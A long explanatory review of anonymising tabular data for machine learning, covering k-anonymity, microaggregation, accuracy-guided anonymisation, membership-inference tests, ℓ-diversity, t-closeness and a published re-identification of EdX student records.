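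Some of the accuracy loss in such experiments comes from how the data is prepared for training rather than from anonymisation itself. In early runs, Slijepčević and colleagues gave each age range its own one-hot column. F1 was poor at small k and rose as k increased, because larger groups left fewer distinct ranges. This odd pattern disappeared when they replaced each range with its average. They suspect that data preparation also explains why a 2014 study by Last and colleagues got much worse results from Mondrian on the Adult dataset.

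### The alternative of deleting the columns

A hospital could delete the quasi-identifiers instead of generalising them. In *The Cost of Privacy*, Brickell and Shmatikov (2008) tested whether generalising is any better than deleting. On the Adult dataset, a decision tree predicted income with 82.79 per cent accuracy when it had exact age, sex and race, and 82.43 per cent without them. The exact columns added only 0.36 points, so coarse versions are unlikely to add more. Of the six columns Brickell and Shmatikov tried to predict, only marital status depended heavily on age, sex and race, with accuracy falling from 69.36 to 58.58 per cent without them.

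Their best-known conclusion is harsher: even a small gain in privacy costs a table nearly all of its value for data mining. They were writing about attribute disclosure. They assumed an attacker who knows a person's quasi-identifiers and guesses the most common confidential value in that person's group, so the same formula gives the attacker's success rate and the model's best accuracy. Among the eight people above, the median cut raises both the attacker's success at guessing readmission and the model's accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent.

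In one of their tests on Adult, occupation was the confidential column. An attacker who knew only how common each occupation was would guess correctly 13.3 per cent of the time. Seeing the exact table would raise that rate by 10.3 percentage points, and seeing a 100-anonymous table instead would still raise it by 9.1. Stricter conditions on the confidential column could reduce the attacker's gain substantially, but models trained on tables that met those conditions did no better than models trained after deleting the quasi-identifiers or the confidential column.

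This is consistent with the mild losses that Slijepčević and colleagues found. Brickell and Shmatikov accept that k-anonymous tables can support accurate models, but object that the same tables still reveal confidential values. If the outcome is confidential and the inputs are all quasi-identifiers, the groups that help the model most are those whose members all had the same outcome, and these groups also reveal each member's outcome.

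Li and Li (2009), in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, replied that Brickell and Shmatikov's harsh conclusion followed from their definitions and needed no experiment. Brickell and Shmatikov had given the researcher, but not the attacker, columns that were neither confidential nor quasi-identifying. With the quasi-identifiers deleted, the researcher could already predict marital status with 58.3 per cent accuracy and the attacker with 46.6 per cent, so the attacker had more to gain from whatever the hospital added back. Li and Li also object to weighing average gains in accuracy against privacy, because a privacy loss falls on a particular person. They would instead measure how much accuracy is lost compared with the raw data.

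Even though the two gains are not comparable, a hospital choosing what to release still needs to know how well a model does without the age, sex and race columns. If deleting them lowers accuracy by a third of a point, there is little reason to keep coarse versions, however one measures the attacker's gain.

### Does microaggregation do less harm?

Ana Rodríguez-Hoyos and colleagues reported in 2018 that microaggregation, which uses averages instead of ranges, often has little effect on accuracy. They used the MDAV algorithm on datasets that included Adult, an Irish census and diabetes records of Pima Indians, and tested the models on original, unaveraged records. The work also forms part of her 2020 thesis, *Contribution to Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Machine Learning Applications*.

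Slijepčević and colleagues tried to check this on Adult with the same six quasi-identifiers and a public implementation of an MDAV variant. Their accuracy on raw data was almost the same as in the earlier study, at 84.26 per cent against 84.63. With microaggregation, accuracy had declined slowly in the earlier study, but in theirs it fell quickly over the first 20 values of k and settled close to that of a model that always predicts the more common class.

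They could not find the cause, because the earlier paper did not provide its code or enough of its model settings. One possible cause was the handling of categories such as marital status. The public software compares them by meaning, whereas the earlier study had converted them to numbers, but doing the same in the new test gave similar results. The test records also differed, because Slijepčević and colleagues used anonymised ones. For now, the claim that microaggregation hardly reduces accuracy is not safe to rely on without a test on the data in question.

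Both teams do agree that the usual measures of distortion are poor predictors of accuracy. Rodríguez Hoyos found this for mean squared error. A follow-up from the same group, *Assessing the Price in Data utility of k-Anonymous Microaggregation* (2019), therefore compared four microaggregation algorithms by the accuracy of the resulting models. Slijepčević and colleagues found that the measured loss can double without affecting the model much.

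### Tests on hospital records and with human guidance

Wei, Benson and Capan (2025) ran the published test closest to the hospital's situation in *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing*. They trained six kinds of classifier to predict sepsis from the records of 119,871 adult patients from two American hospitals. They compared k-anonymity by microaggregation with a clustering method by Zheng and colleagues, which also requires varied confidential values in each group, and with their own optimisation method, MO-OBAM. They averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test data.

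| Classifier and measure | Raw data | k-anonymity | Zheng and colleagues | MO-OBAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, precision | 0.709 | 0.704 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Logistic regression, recall | 0.620 | 0.617 | 0.620 | 0.617 |
| Random forest, precision | 0.709 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Random forest, recall | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Support vector machine, precision | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
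| Support vector machine, recall | 0.610 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.573 |

Wei and colleagues report that anonymising data with MO-OBAM changed model performance by only 2 per cent. That holds for five of the six classifiers, but the support vector machine lost 6 per cent of its recall. The other two methods preserved performance about as well, but MO-OBAM protected privacy better. At k = 5, it left 2,954 patients in groups of fewer than ten, compared with 35,480 under k-anonymity.

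The small losses are less surprising because the researchers coarsened only six of the table's 106 columns: age, sex, race, ethnicity, length of stay and number of visits. The models could still use exact medical histories and diagnosis flags. The researchers did not compare these models with one trained without the six columns, so the result may mean either that anonymisation preserved the columns' information or that this information added little to the models' accuracy.

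Another approach is to let people decide which columns to protect from coarsening. *Human-Centered Interactive Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Gajavalli, 2025) tested this by having participants either set the importance of each column with sliders or sort records into clusters by hand. The experiment used part of the Adult dataset, four classifiers and k from 5 to 200. For predicting marital status, the slider weights consistently did better than equal weights. For education, the slider weights generally did better than the weights from hand-sorting, but equal weights did best at higher k. For income, equal weights usually did better than both.

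The detailed results do not support Gajavalli's conclusion that the interactive method outperformed the others. The sorting exercise used only 500 rows, and some participants may not have taken it seriously. The method did well on marital status because the table also has a "relationship" column that nearly gives the answer, and participants gave that column a high weight. People can evidently help when they know which column matters. Gajavalli suggests that stereotypes about sex and race may have misled participants on income.

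### Who bears the loss

A model's overall accuracy can fall only slightly even when it becomes much less accurate for a small group. If 3 per cent of the hospital's patients are over 90, and the model's accuracy for them falls from 80 to 50 per cent, its overall accuracy falls by less than one point. Such patients are also the most likely to be affected, because rare records need the most coarsening.

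In the sepsis data, about a third of patients were in groups of fewer than ten before anonymisation. These patients included nearly everyone with more than two hospital visits, almost all Hispanic or Latino patients and nearly half of those over 70. In the training sample, 20.9 per cent of them had sepsis, compared with 16.7 per cent of all patients.

Wei and colleagues tried deleting the patients who were easiest to re-identify and leaving everyone else's data exact. Recall fell by 17 to 42 per cent for five of the six classifiers, with the random forest dropping from 0.60 to 0.35. The sixth, naive Bayes, found more cases but raised many more false alarms. Coarsening everyone's data did far less damage, but it may still have made the models less accurate for the patients who are easiest to re-identify. The procedure replaced each category with the most common one in the group, so a Hispanic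 patient grouped with four non-Hispanic patients became non-Hispanic in the table. The main results give precision and recall only for all patients together, so they don't show whether accuracy fell for these patients.

Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, did measure the effect by sex and race. They used Adult, a newer census dataset and COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records with risk scores, and averaged their results over 40 runs. One of their measures is the gap in true positive rates: among people who really are high earners, the share of men the model recognises minus the share of women. On Adult this gap was 0.2 with raw data and nearly 0.8 at k = 100. A gap of 0.8 means that the model recognises at least 80 per cent of high earners of one sex and at most 20 per cent of the other. (The abstract speaks of up to four orders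 of magnitude, but this increase is fourfold.)

The majority rule from the start of this section suggests how such a gap can arise. Fewer women than men in the Adult dataset are high earners. When the groups are large, a high-earning woman will often be in a group made up mostly of low earners, and the model then predicts a low income for everyone in it.

The sex gap on Adult is the study's most extreme example, and it arose under severe conditions. Arcolezi and colleagues treated every column except the outcome as a quasi-identifier and let the software delete up to 20 per cent of the records, because the larger values of k could not be reached with a lower limit. The race gap on Adult grew only slightly, and only at some values of k. On the other two datasets, at least two of the study's three measures of inequality got worse for both sex and race. The pattern was the same with less data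 or a different classifier.

Raising the suppression limit from 10 to 50 per cent at k = 10 sometimes narrowed the gaps, sometimes widened them and sometimes left them unchanged, so suppressing outliers does not seem to be the main source of the inequality in these tests. Models trained on anonymised data also treated similar people more alike, but the researchers warn against counting this as fairness, since coarsening has simply made people's records look the same.

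The inequality may be avoidable. González-Zelaya, Salas and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Private Data Preprocessing through Microaggregation*, designed a form of microaggregation for both fairness and privacy. They report only a small loss of predictive performance on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. An organisation would have to choose such a method deliberately, because ordinary algorithms form groups without accounting for how the model treats different people.

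### How to measure the cost

The hospital should set aside a random sample of raw records for testing before it generalises anything, and compute the ranges only from the rest. If it generalises the whole table first, the test patients influence the ranges, and suppression can remove the hardest cases from the test data as well as the training data, even though the model will be used on such patients. It should then test the retrained model on the sample, converted with the same rule that it will apply to new patients, and the original model on the exact records.

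Two further comparisons are easy to make. The first is with a model trained without the quasi-identifiers, which shows whether the generalised columns are worth keeping. The second is with a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. In the full sepsis data, only 3,851 of the 119,871 patients had sepsis, so a model that never predicted it would be 96.8 per cent accurate but miss every case. Precision and recall would show this problem.

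Testing one value of k is not enough. With the mammography data, a team that tested only k = 50 would have had no warning of the collapse at k = 59. The hospital should test several values, including those just above and below the one it prefers, and repeat each test with different random splits. If the results change sharply from one k to the next, the score at the chosen k may be due to chance.

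Finally, the hospital should report recall and false alarms separately by sex, ethnicity and age band, and for the patients who were in the smallest groups before generalisation. The test sample will often include few patients from some of these groups. If it has only 50 patients over 90, a measured accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, so the hospital may need several years of records to find out whether the retrained model works for these patients.

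## Letting the original model guide the generalisation, then retraining

Mondrian's median cut limited the eight patients to 75 per cent accuracy. It grouped the 41-year-old, who was not readmitted, with three older patients who were readmitted, because that left four people on each side. If the cut had fallen one person later, a model predicting the more common outcome in each group would have been right for seven of the eight. Mondrian does not use outcomes to choose its cuts. Some other methods take into account the outcomes, or the predictions of a model already trained on the raw data.

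### Cutting the table to suit one prediction

*Transforming Data to Satisfy Privacy Constraints* (Iyengar, 2002) scores each possible version of a table by how well its groups separate the outcomes. Its classification metric gives a record a penalty of 1 if the data holder suppresses it or if its outcome differs from the majority outcome in its group, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average penalty across all records. If no records are suppressed, the score equals one minus the best possible accuracy of a model that uses only quasi-identifiers.

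To find a low score, Iyengar used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. On 30,162 records from the Adult census data, with eight quasi-identifiers, the search took 18 hours on a computer of the time. Iyengar ran it for values of k from 10 to 500 and trained a decision tree on each resulting table to predict income. The trees had error rates between 17.3 and 18.5 per cent, against 17.1 per cent on the raw data. Iyengar also searched for tables that lost as little precision overall as possible, regardless of how they would be used. Trees trained on those did much worse, and from k = 200 upwards they always predicted the more common income class.

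At k = 250, the table made for predicting income had lost five of its eight columns: type of employer, occupation, race, sex and native country. It split age at 39 and kept three levels of education and three of marital status, so it could contain at most 18 combinations. By the general measure of lost precision, it scored about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means nothing is left. The trees stayed accurate because income in this dataset depends mainly on a few columns, but the table was useless for studying occupation. A data holder could have got much the same result by deleting the five columns.

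The error rates are slightly too low because Iyengar chose the cuts using the outcomes of all the records, including those later held back to test the trees.

In 2006 the inventors of Mondrian adapted their algorithm in a similar way. The new version still divides the table one cut at a time, but chooses the cut that most reduces uncertainty about the outcome, as an ordinary decision tree does. LeFevre, DeWitt and Ramakrishnan (2008), in *Workload-aware anonymization techniques for large-scale datasets*, extended this to tables too big to fit in a computer's memory. To train a model on the result, they turned each range into two numbers, so the age range 41–58 became 41 in one column and 58 in another. New patients' ages then need the same conversion.

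### From outcomes to a model's predictions

Iyengar, like LeFevre and colleagues, wanted to publish a table and so did not tailor it to any particular model. Goldsteen and colleagues wanted to release a model and already had one trained on the raw records. Their procedure, which they call accuracy-guided anonymisation, has five steps.

1. Train the original model on the raw table.
2. Run the model on the records and note its prediction for each one.
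3. Fit a decision tree that reproduces those predictions from the quasi-identifiers alone, allowing no leaf (an end point of the tree) with fewer than k records.
4. Treat each leaf as a group, and replace the quasi-identifiers of everyone in it with those of one representative member.
5. Put the remaining columns back unchanged and retrain the model with its old architecture and settings.

The hospital doesn't have to draw up any hierarchies for this, because the tree finds the cuts itself. A common way to choose them is by Gini impurity. If p_c is the share of a group's records with prediction c, the impurity is

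G = 1 − Σ_c p_c²

which is 0 when everyone in the group has the same prediction. At each step the tree makes the cut that gives the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size.

Suppose the original model predicts readmission only for the patients aged 43, 45 and 58, so its one mistake is the 32-year-old. With k = 3, the tree can cut in three places. The last column of the table gives the mean certainty penalty, the general measure of lost precision used earlier for the same patients.

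| Cut | Younger group: predicted readmissions | Older group: predicted readmissions | Weighted impurity | Mean certainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 34 and 36 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Between 36 and 41 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Between 41 and 43 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.44 |

The tree cuts at 42, between 41 and 43. This cut scores slightly worse than Mondrian's on the certainty penalty, but it reproduces all eight of the original model's predictions.

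The next step is to choose a representative for each leaf. Suppose the table also lists earlier hospital visits as a quasi-identifier, and the three older patients have these values:

| Age | Earlier visits | Distance from the medians |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 2 | √(2² + 1²) = 2.2 |
| 45 | 6 | √(0² + 3²) = 3.0 |
| 58 | 3 | √(13² + 0²) = 13.0 |

The median age is 45 and the median number of visits is 3, but no patient has both values. Goldsteen and colleagues use the real record closest to the medians among those with the leaf's majority label. Here that is the 43-year-old's, so all three patients become 43-year-olds with two earlier visits. They found that real records gave higher accuracy than alternatives such as averages, and suggest this is because real records are more realistic.

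Using a real record can reveal that someone was in the table. If only one person in the district is 43 with two earlier visits, an outsider who knows how the hospital made the table can tell that she was in it. The 1/k bound still holds, because it doesn't cover presence in the table.

The retrained model accepts new patients' exact values, which Goldsteen and colleagues count as an advantage over LeFevre and colleagues' approach. But retraining can shift the model's boundaries, as it can with midpoints. If age were the only column, the two groups' representatives would be 34 and 45, and a retrained decision tree would split at 39.5 instead of 42, which would put a new patient aged 41 on the wrong side. Goldsteen and colleagues tested their models on exact records, so their accuracy figures include any such errors.

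Goldsteen later described plans to build the procedure into a system for diagnosing melanoma. A separate tool would coarsen new patients' data before the system uploaded it to the cloud.

### Why predictions might work better than outcomes

If no original model exists, the procedure can use the recorded outcomes instead. Goldsteen and colleagues tried both and found that using outcomes sometimes gave lower accuracy, especially for neural networks. They suggest that a tree can copy an existing model's decision boundaries more easily than it can learn the original task. A patient like the 32-year-old, whose outcome goes against the pattern, may cause a tree fitted to outcomes to put a cut in the wrong place, but she does not affect a tree fitted to predictions if the original model has already treated her as an exception.

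This benefit disappears if the original model has memorised its training records. A random forest often classifies all of them correctly, which makes its predictions on them identical to the outcomes. To get different information from the predictions, the hospital would have to run the forest on records outside its training set. Goldsteen and colleagues describe doing that, but it creates a problem for k.

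If the hospital outsources the retraining to a cloud provider, it can train a simple model itself on part of the table and use that as the original model. The provider doesn't have to change its training software, whereas it would for differential privacy.

### How much accuracy the guidance saves

Goldsteen and colleagues compared their guided method with Mondrian and two other general-purpose algorithms. One arranges the records along a single curve and cuts it into segments, and the other takes its groups from a database index. The guided method gave more accurate models than all three on both the Adult and Lending Club data. Its advantage was greatest with a high k and many quasi-identifiers.

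Iyengar, and later LeFevre and colleagues, had found much smaller differences between guided and ordinary methods in some of their tests. Goldsteen and colleagues think this may be because the earlier models were poor to begin with and so had little accuracy to lose. In the 2020 version of their paper, a decision tree on the raw Adult data was 90.25 per cent accurate and a random forest 91.89 per cent. Those figures are unusually high for this dataset. Iyengar's tree reached 82.9 per cent, and Slijepčević and colleagues reported about 84 per cent on raw data in their microaggregation test. Differences in data preparation may explain some of this gap, so comparing accuracy before and after generalisation within one study is safer than comparing accuracy across studies.

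A newer comparison, *VeriX-Anon* (Daga and Ramu, 2026), covers more datasets. Daga and Ramu wanted to help data owners check whether a cloud provider had run the anonymisation algorithm they paid for. A provider could save computing time by splitting the table at random, and the owner could not tell this from the generalised table alone. To measure the damage, Daga and Ramu compared target-driven splitting, which picks the column that best separates the recorded outcomes, with blind splitting, which picks a column at random. Both methods split at the median, kept at least 2k records in each group, and replaced ranges with midpoints.

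The experiments used seven datasets on subjects including income, bank marketing, hospital readmission, electricity prices and credit default, with 11 values of k for each. Target-driven splitting did better in every comparison. Its average advantage in F1 ranged from 0.058 to 0.362 across the datasets, and the p-value was 0.001 or less on six of the seven.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the p-values add little. With 11 pairs, the test cannot give a p-value below about 0.001, and it gives that value whenever one method wins all 11. The pairs are also not independent, because they come from the same dataset at different values of k. A bigger limitation is that the baseline chose which column to cut at random. Mondrian cuts the column with the widest range, which is usually more sensible. On Adult, Slijepčević and colleagues found that a random forest lost almost no F1 with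 ordinary Mondrian at any k up to 100, so guidance could hardly have improved F1 there. The large gaps show how much damage careless cuts can do, but they probably overstate what the hospital would gain by switching from a good general-purpose algorithm.

Very wide tables remain difficult even with guidance. One of the seven datasets, Nomao, has 118 quasi-identifiers. Daga and Ramu measured how much each column contributed to a model's predictions before and after generalisation. On Nomao, target-driven splitting changed these contributions as much as blind splitting did. The model trained on the target-driven table still had a better F1 than the one trained on the blindly split table, but it relied on the columns quite differently from a model trained on raw data.

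Neither study compared its guided method with simply deleting the quasi-identifiers. Deletion would have left nothing to train on in Daga and Ramu's Adult test, because all 14 columns were quasi-identifiers. The comparison would have been informative for the Lending Club data, where Goldsteen and colleagues coarsened only 18 of the 43 columns they used. As with the sepsis models, the columns left exact may have contained most of the useful information.

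Goldsteen and colleagues recognise that columns that help identify people may be unnecessary. Many data scientists drop the less useful columns before training. If they do this on the raw table, they may keep a quasi-identifier when a harmless column would have worked as well. They are more likely to keep the harmless column if they generalise the data first.

### Tests against attacks

Goldsteen and colleagues also tested whether the procedure protects against membership inference. They trained a second model to tell the target model's training records from others, using the target model's output for each record and the record's true label. Half the records came from the target model's training data, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

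| Model | k | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Attack accuracy before | Attack accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Lending Club | 100 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, Adult | 50 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The forest lost no measurable accuracy, and the attack on it became barely better than guessing. The neural network's result is much less attractive. About 76 per cent of the people in Adult are in the lower income class, so a rule that always predicts that class is already 76 per cent accurate. The original network beat this rule by 13 points and the retrained one by only 5. In return, the attack lost 3 points, which were all it had. (An average near 0.5 can also hide a few people whom an attacker could pick out with confidence.)

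After retraining on the generalised loans, the forest still classified 100 per cent of its training records correctly, compared with 92 per cent of new ones. The simple rule applied earlier to the Texas model, guessing "member" whenever the model is right, would therefore be correct 54 per cent of the time, better than the trained attack's 51 per cent. However, an attacker would normally have the members' exact records, and the rule would do worse if the forest made more mistakes on those than on the generalised versions it was trained on. The hospital can check this for its own model by running the training patients' exact records through it.

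A forest can fit its training data perfectly even though every borrower now shares 18 values with about a hundred others. The other 25 columns are still exact and contain enough detail to distinguish the members of a group.

Goldsteen and colleagues then compared their method with existing implementations of differential privacy. For the same resistance to attack, their models' accuracy was comparable and sometimes slightly better. They also cite Jayaraman and Evans, who found that the success of attacks depends on how much noise training actually adds, and that ε alone is a poor indicator of it.

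That supports using attacks as a practical measure of privacy. But two models that resist the same attack equally well may differ greatly against a stronger one. Only the differentially private model has a guaranteed limit on how well a stronger attack could do, and that limit is very loose if ε is large.

Goldsteen and colleagues also tested attribute inference, in which an attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to work out a missing value. They used Nursery, a public dataset about ranking applications to nursery schools, and report that their method also protects against this attack. Nursery is an odd choice for a privacy test because its 12,960 rows are not real families. It has one row for every possible combination of eight attributes, so no attribute can be guessed from the others. In a hospital table, an attacker could often guess a missing value from the patient's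 age and diagnosis without using the model.

The method failed on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping histories that Shokri and colleagues used in their attacks. It has 600 yes-or-no columns, one per product, and the model sorts shoppers into a hundred types. An unprotected model was right 66 per cent of the time, and a differentially private one reached 42 per cent. With the guided method, accuracy never exceeded 24 per cent, even at k = 2. Few shoppers have similar histories across 600 products, so even in a group of two, one person's history is a poor substitute for the other's. Goldsteen and colleagues accept that their method does not suit tables with very many columns or very distinctive records.

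### Does every group still contain k people?

The procedure guarantees groups of at least k only if the tree is fitted to the same records that the hospital then generalises. In their experiments, however, Goldsteen and colleagues report using 40 per cent of the data to train the original model, another 40 per cent to fit the tree, and the last 20 per cent for testing. They generalised the records used to train the original model, so the minimum of k per leaf applied to different people from those in the generalised table.

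Suppose a leaf has exactly k of the records used to fit the tree, and an equally large second sample puts k records in it on average. The number N that it really receives varies by chance, roughly according to a Poisson distribution:

P(N < k) = Σ_{j=0}^{k−1} e^(−k) k^j / j!

The share of such leaves that would be too small is 44 per cent for k = 5 and 49 per cent for k = 100. With k = 100 the shortfall is usually minor, since only about 2 per cent of these leaves would have fewer than 80 records. With k = 2 it is serious, because 27 per cent would contain exactly one person, who could not be confused with anyone else in the leaf. Leaves that held well over k records when the tree was fitted are safer.

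Iyengar had already seen this happen when he applied cuts chosen on the 30,162 Adult records to a second table of 15,060. He had to suppress more records than when he chose new cuts for the second table. Goldsteen and colleagues' procedure has no suppression step to catch groups that are too small.

Other parts of their paper contradict the description of the split. The pseudocode fits the tree to a table and generalises that same table, and the text justifies k-anonymity on that basis. The published software appears to follow the pseudocode. IBM released the method in its open-source AI Privacy Toolkit, whose documentation, *apt.anonymization package*, describes a function that takes one dataset with the original model's predictions and returns that dataset anonymised. The company Holistic AI adapted the function for its own library. Its public code, *Source code for holisticai.security.mitigation._anonymization*,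 fits the tree and forms the groups on the same rows, so each group has at least k members. A hospital that uses this code gets the k it chooses, but it is unclear whether the data used to train the models in the published experiments met the chosen k.

The code also differs from the paper by choosing representative values one column at a time, so the three older patients above would become 45-year-olds with three earlier visits, a combination that none of them has. This makes a real patient's full set of quasi-identifiers less likely to appear in the table, but it also loses the realism that Goldsteen and colleagues thought helped accuracy.

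The software also builds the tree from all the columns by default, while the pseudocode uses only the quasi-identifiers. If diagnosis is the best predictor of readmission, the tree may split on diagnosis first and put heart patients aged 40 to 90 in one leaf, giving them all the same age. The groups still have k members, but age may lose much more detail than the hospital expected. An option restricts the tree to the quasi-identifiers. Because of these differences, the published accuracy figures may not apply to a model made with the software, and the hospital should measure its own model's accuracy. It should also count how many rows share each combination of quasi-identifiers in the finished table, which takes one line of code and would reveal any group smaller than k.

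### Columns that stay exact

The guarantee covers only the columns on the list of quasi-identifiers. For the Adult dataset, Goldsteen and colleagues used lists of 12, 10 and 8 columns. They based the shortest on Iyengar's list but replaced age with family relationship. In the runs with that list, every person's exact age stayed in the table, along with their capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours.

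The outcome also stays exact, since the model has to learn it, and guidance makes it easier to infer. Iyengar warned against using his method to predict a sensitive attribute, because it deliberately groups people with the same value. An outsider could be only 75 per cent sure that the 58-year-old had been readmitted under Mondrian's cut, but can be certain under the guided cut because everyone in that group had been.

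Goldsteen and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended with rules that require varied confidential values within each group. Such rules are easy to add unless the confidential column is the one being predicted. In that case they conflict with the tree, which is built to find groups whose members all have the same prediction. A hospital that wants to predict readmission and also keep it secret would have to give up some of the accuracy that the original model's guidance was meant to preserve.

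## How people can still be identified in a generalised table

Outsiders may obtain the generalised table as well as the model, for example from a nearest-neighbour model's file or through a cloud provider. Anyone who has the table can sometimes identify patients in it without attacking the model, even though every group has at least k members.

### Groups that share a diagnosis

Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, imagine a hospital in upstate New York that publishes a 4-anonymous table of its inpatients. One of the groups looks like this:

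| ZIP code | Age | Nationality | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130\*\* | 30–39 | \* | Cancer |
| 130\*\* | 30–39 | \* | Cancer |
| 130\*\* | 30–39 | \* | Cancer |
| 130\*\* | 30–39 | \* | Cancer |

A woman sees an ambulance take away her neighbour, a 31-year-old American from ZIP code 13053. She can't tell which of the four matching rows is his, but all four list cancer, so she learns that he has it. Machanavajjhala and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack.

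Some groups like this arise by chance. If diagnosis i makes up a share p_i of the table and has nothing to do with the quasi-identifiers, the probability that all k members of a group have the same diagnosis is

Σ_i p_i^k

With three equally common diagnoses and k = 5, the chance that everyone in a group has the same diagnosis is 1/81. In a table of 60,000 people in 12,000 groups, Machanavajjhala and colleagues would expect about 148 such uniform groups, which would reveal the diagnoses of 740 people. Raising k to 10 would reduce the expected number of uniform groups to less than one. But real diagnoses depend on age and other quasi-identifiers, which makes uniform groups more common, and Goldsteen and colleagues' guided method is designed to search for cuts that produce them.

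The harm from a uniform group depends on the value its members share. If 20 per cent of the 60,000 patients were readmitted, chance alone would produce about 3,900 groups in which nobody was readmitted and only about four in which everybody was.

An attacker can also use general knowledge to rule out some values in a mixed group. In the same imaginary table, a 21-year-old Japanese woman belongs to a group with two cases of heart disease and two of viral infection. Heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, so an acquaintance can be nearly certain that she has a viral infection.

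Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity to deal with both problems. It requires each group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the confidential column. In the simplest version, this means ℓ different values, so an attacker has to rule out ℓ − 1 of them to be certain. That version would accept a group with 49 cancer patients and one flu patient. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If p_s is the share of the group with value s, every group must satisfy

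−Σ_s p_s log p_s ≥ log ℓ

An even split between two diagnoses just reaches ℓ = 2, while the 49-to-1 group reaches only about 1.1. A third version, recursive (c, ℓ)-diversity, requires the count of the most common value to be less than c times the combined count of the ℓ-th most common value and all rarer ones.

### Groups where a diagnosis is unusually likely

Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, show that a group can pass these tests and still expose its members. Suppose a table holds 10,000 results of a test for a virus, and 1 per cent are positive. One group has four members:

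| ZIP code | Age | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| 476\*\* | 20–29 | Positive |
| 476\*\* | 20–29 | Positive |
| 476\*\* | 20–29 | Negative |
| 476\*\* | 20–29 | Negative |

This group has equal numbers of positive and negative results, so it is as diverse as a group with two possible results can be. But anyone who knows that a colleague is in it would put her chance of having the virus at 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent. In a group with 49 positive results and one negative, the chance would be 98 per cent. A group with 49 negative results and one positive would be equally diverse under every version of ℓ-diversity, because the definition does not depend on which value is sensitive.

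ℓ-diversity can also remove more detail from the table than necessary. Every group must contain both results, so each needs at least one of the 100 positive patients, and the table can have at most 100 groups. But a group with only negative results would not reveal anything embarrassing. ℓ-diversity also does not account for similarity between values. For example, a group with one case each of gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer is 3-diverse, but it still reveals that everyone in it has a stomach disease.

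Li and colleagues therefore compare each group with the whole table. They treat the overall distribution of the confidential column as public, since publishing any version of the table reveals it. A table satisfies t-closeness if every group's distribution is within a distance t of the overall one. For a yes-or-no column, the distance is the difference between the two proportions, so the half-positive group's distance is 0.49. With t = 0.1, no group could be more than 11 per cent positive, so a group with one positive patient would need at least ten members.

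For ordered values such as salaries, they use the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if probability were earth to be shovelled from value to value. With m evenly spaced values, where p_j and q_j are the shares of value j in the group and in the table, it equals

D = (1/(m − 1)) × Σ_i |Σ_{j≤i} (p_j − q_j)|

In one example, nine people earn 3,000, 4,000 and so on up to 11,000. A group earning 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 has a distance of 0.375 from the salary distribution of the whole table, and a group earning 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 has a distance of 0.167. Both groups have three different salaries, but the first reveals more because its members have the three lowest salaries in the table.

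The t-closeness rule limits what the table can show about the link between quasi-identifiers and the confidential column. Li and colleagues accept this as the rule's purpose. But if the hospital wants to predict the confidential column, a small t leaves its model little to learn from age and postcode. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez point out that the rule protects very little when t is large, and that it cannot help when everyone in the table has the same confidential value. For example, a table of HIV patients satisfies t-closeness even with t = 0.

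### Columns missing from the list

Both rules assume that an attacker can narrow the search to a group but no further. That fails if the attacker knows a column that the hospital left exact. Here the hospital listed postcode and age as quasi-identifiers, but not the month of admission:

| Postcode | Age | Month of admission | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350\* | 41–58 | January | Asthma |
| 350\* | 41–58 | March | Depression |
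| 350\* | 41–58 | June | Diabetes |
| 350\* | 41–58 | October | Hepatitis |

The group has four members, each with a different diagnosis, but a neighbour who remembers that the ambulance came in March can still pick out the right row.

In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) found this weakness in a dataset that specialists had prepared. Harvard and MIT had published the records of 476,532 students who took courses on their online platform, EdX. They chose k = 5 to comply with the US law on student records, and also required at least two different final grades in each group. They grouped the students in each course by gender, year of birth, country and number of forum posts, and separately grouped students by the set of courses they had taken. But they didn't require students to match on all of these columns at once, and they didn't use level of education or certificates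 earned to form groups, though many people list both on LinkedIn.

When Cohen combined all the listed columns, 7.1 per cent of the students were unique. Many students had left some of their details blank, so a row that looks unique might not be. Counting a blank as a possible match for any value reduced the share to 1.9 per cent, or 9,125 students. He then considered an employer who knows only what a CV would show. Of the 16,224 students with at least one certificate, 732 were unique on those details even after allowing for blanks, and 333 of those had failed at least one course.

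He searched for 135 students on LinkedIn by hand, using a $119.95 one-month subscription, and found three. Each had failed to complete a course. He was 90 to 95 per cent confident in the matches but could not confirm them because his university's ethics board had told him not to contact the students. After he reported the first match, Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one.

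Three out of 135 is a low success rate, especially since Cohen had chosen students who should have been easy to match. The rate is a poor guide to the risk for an average student. However, Cohen attributes the limits of the attack mainly to blanks in the original data, and the groups of five did not protect these three people.

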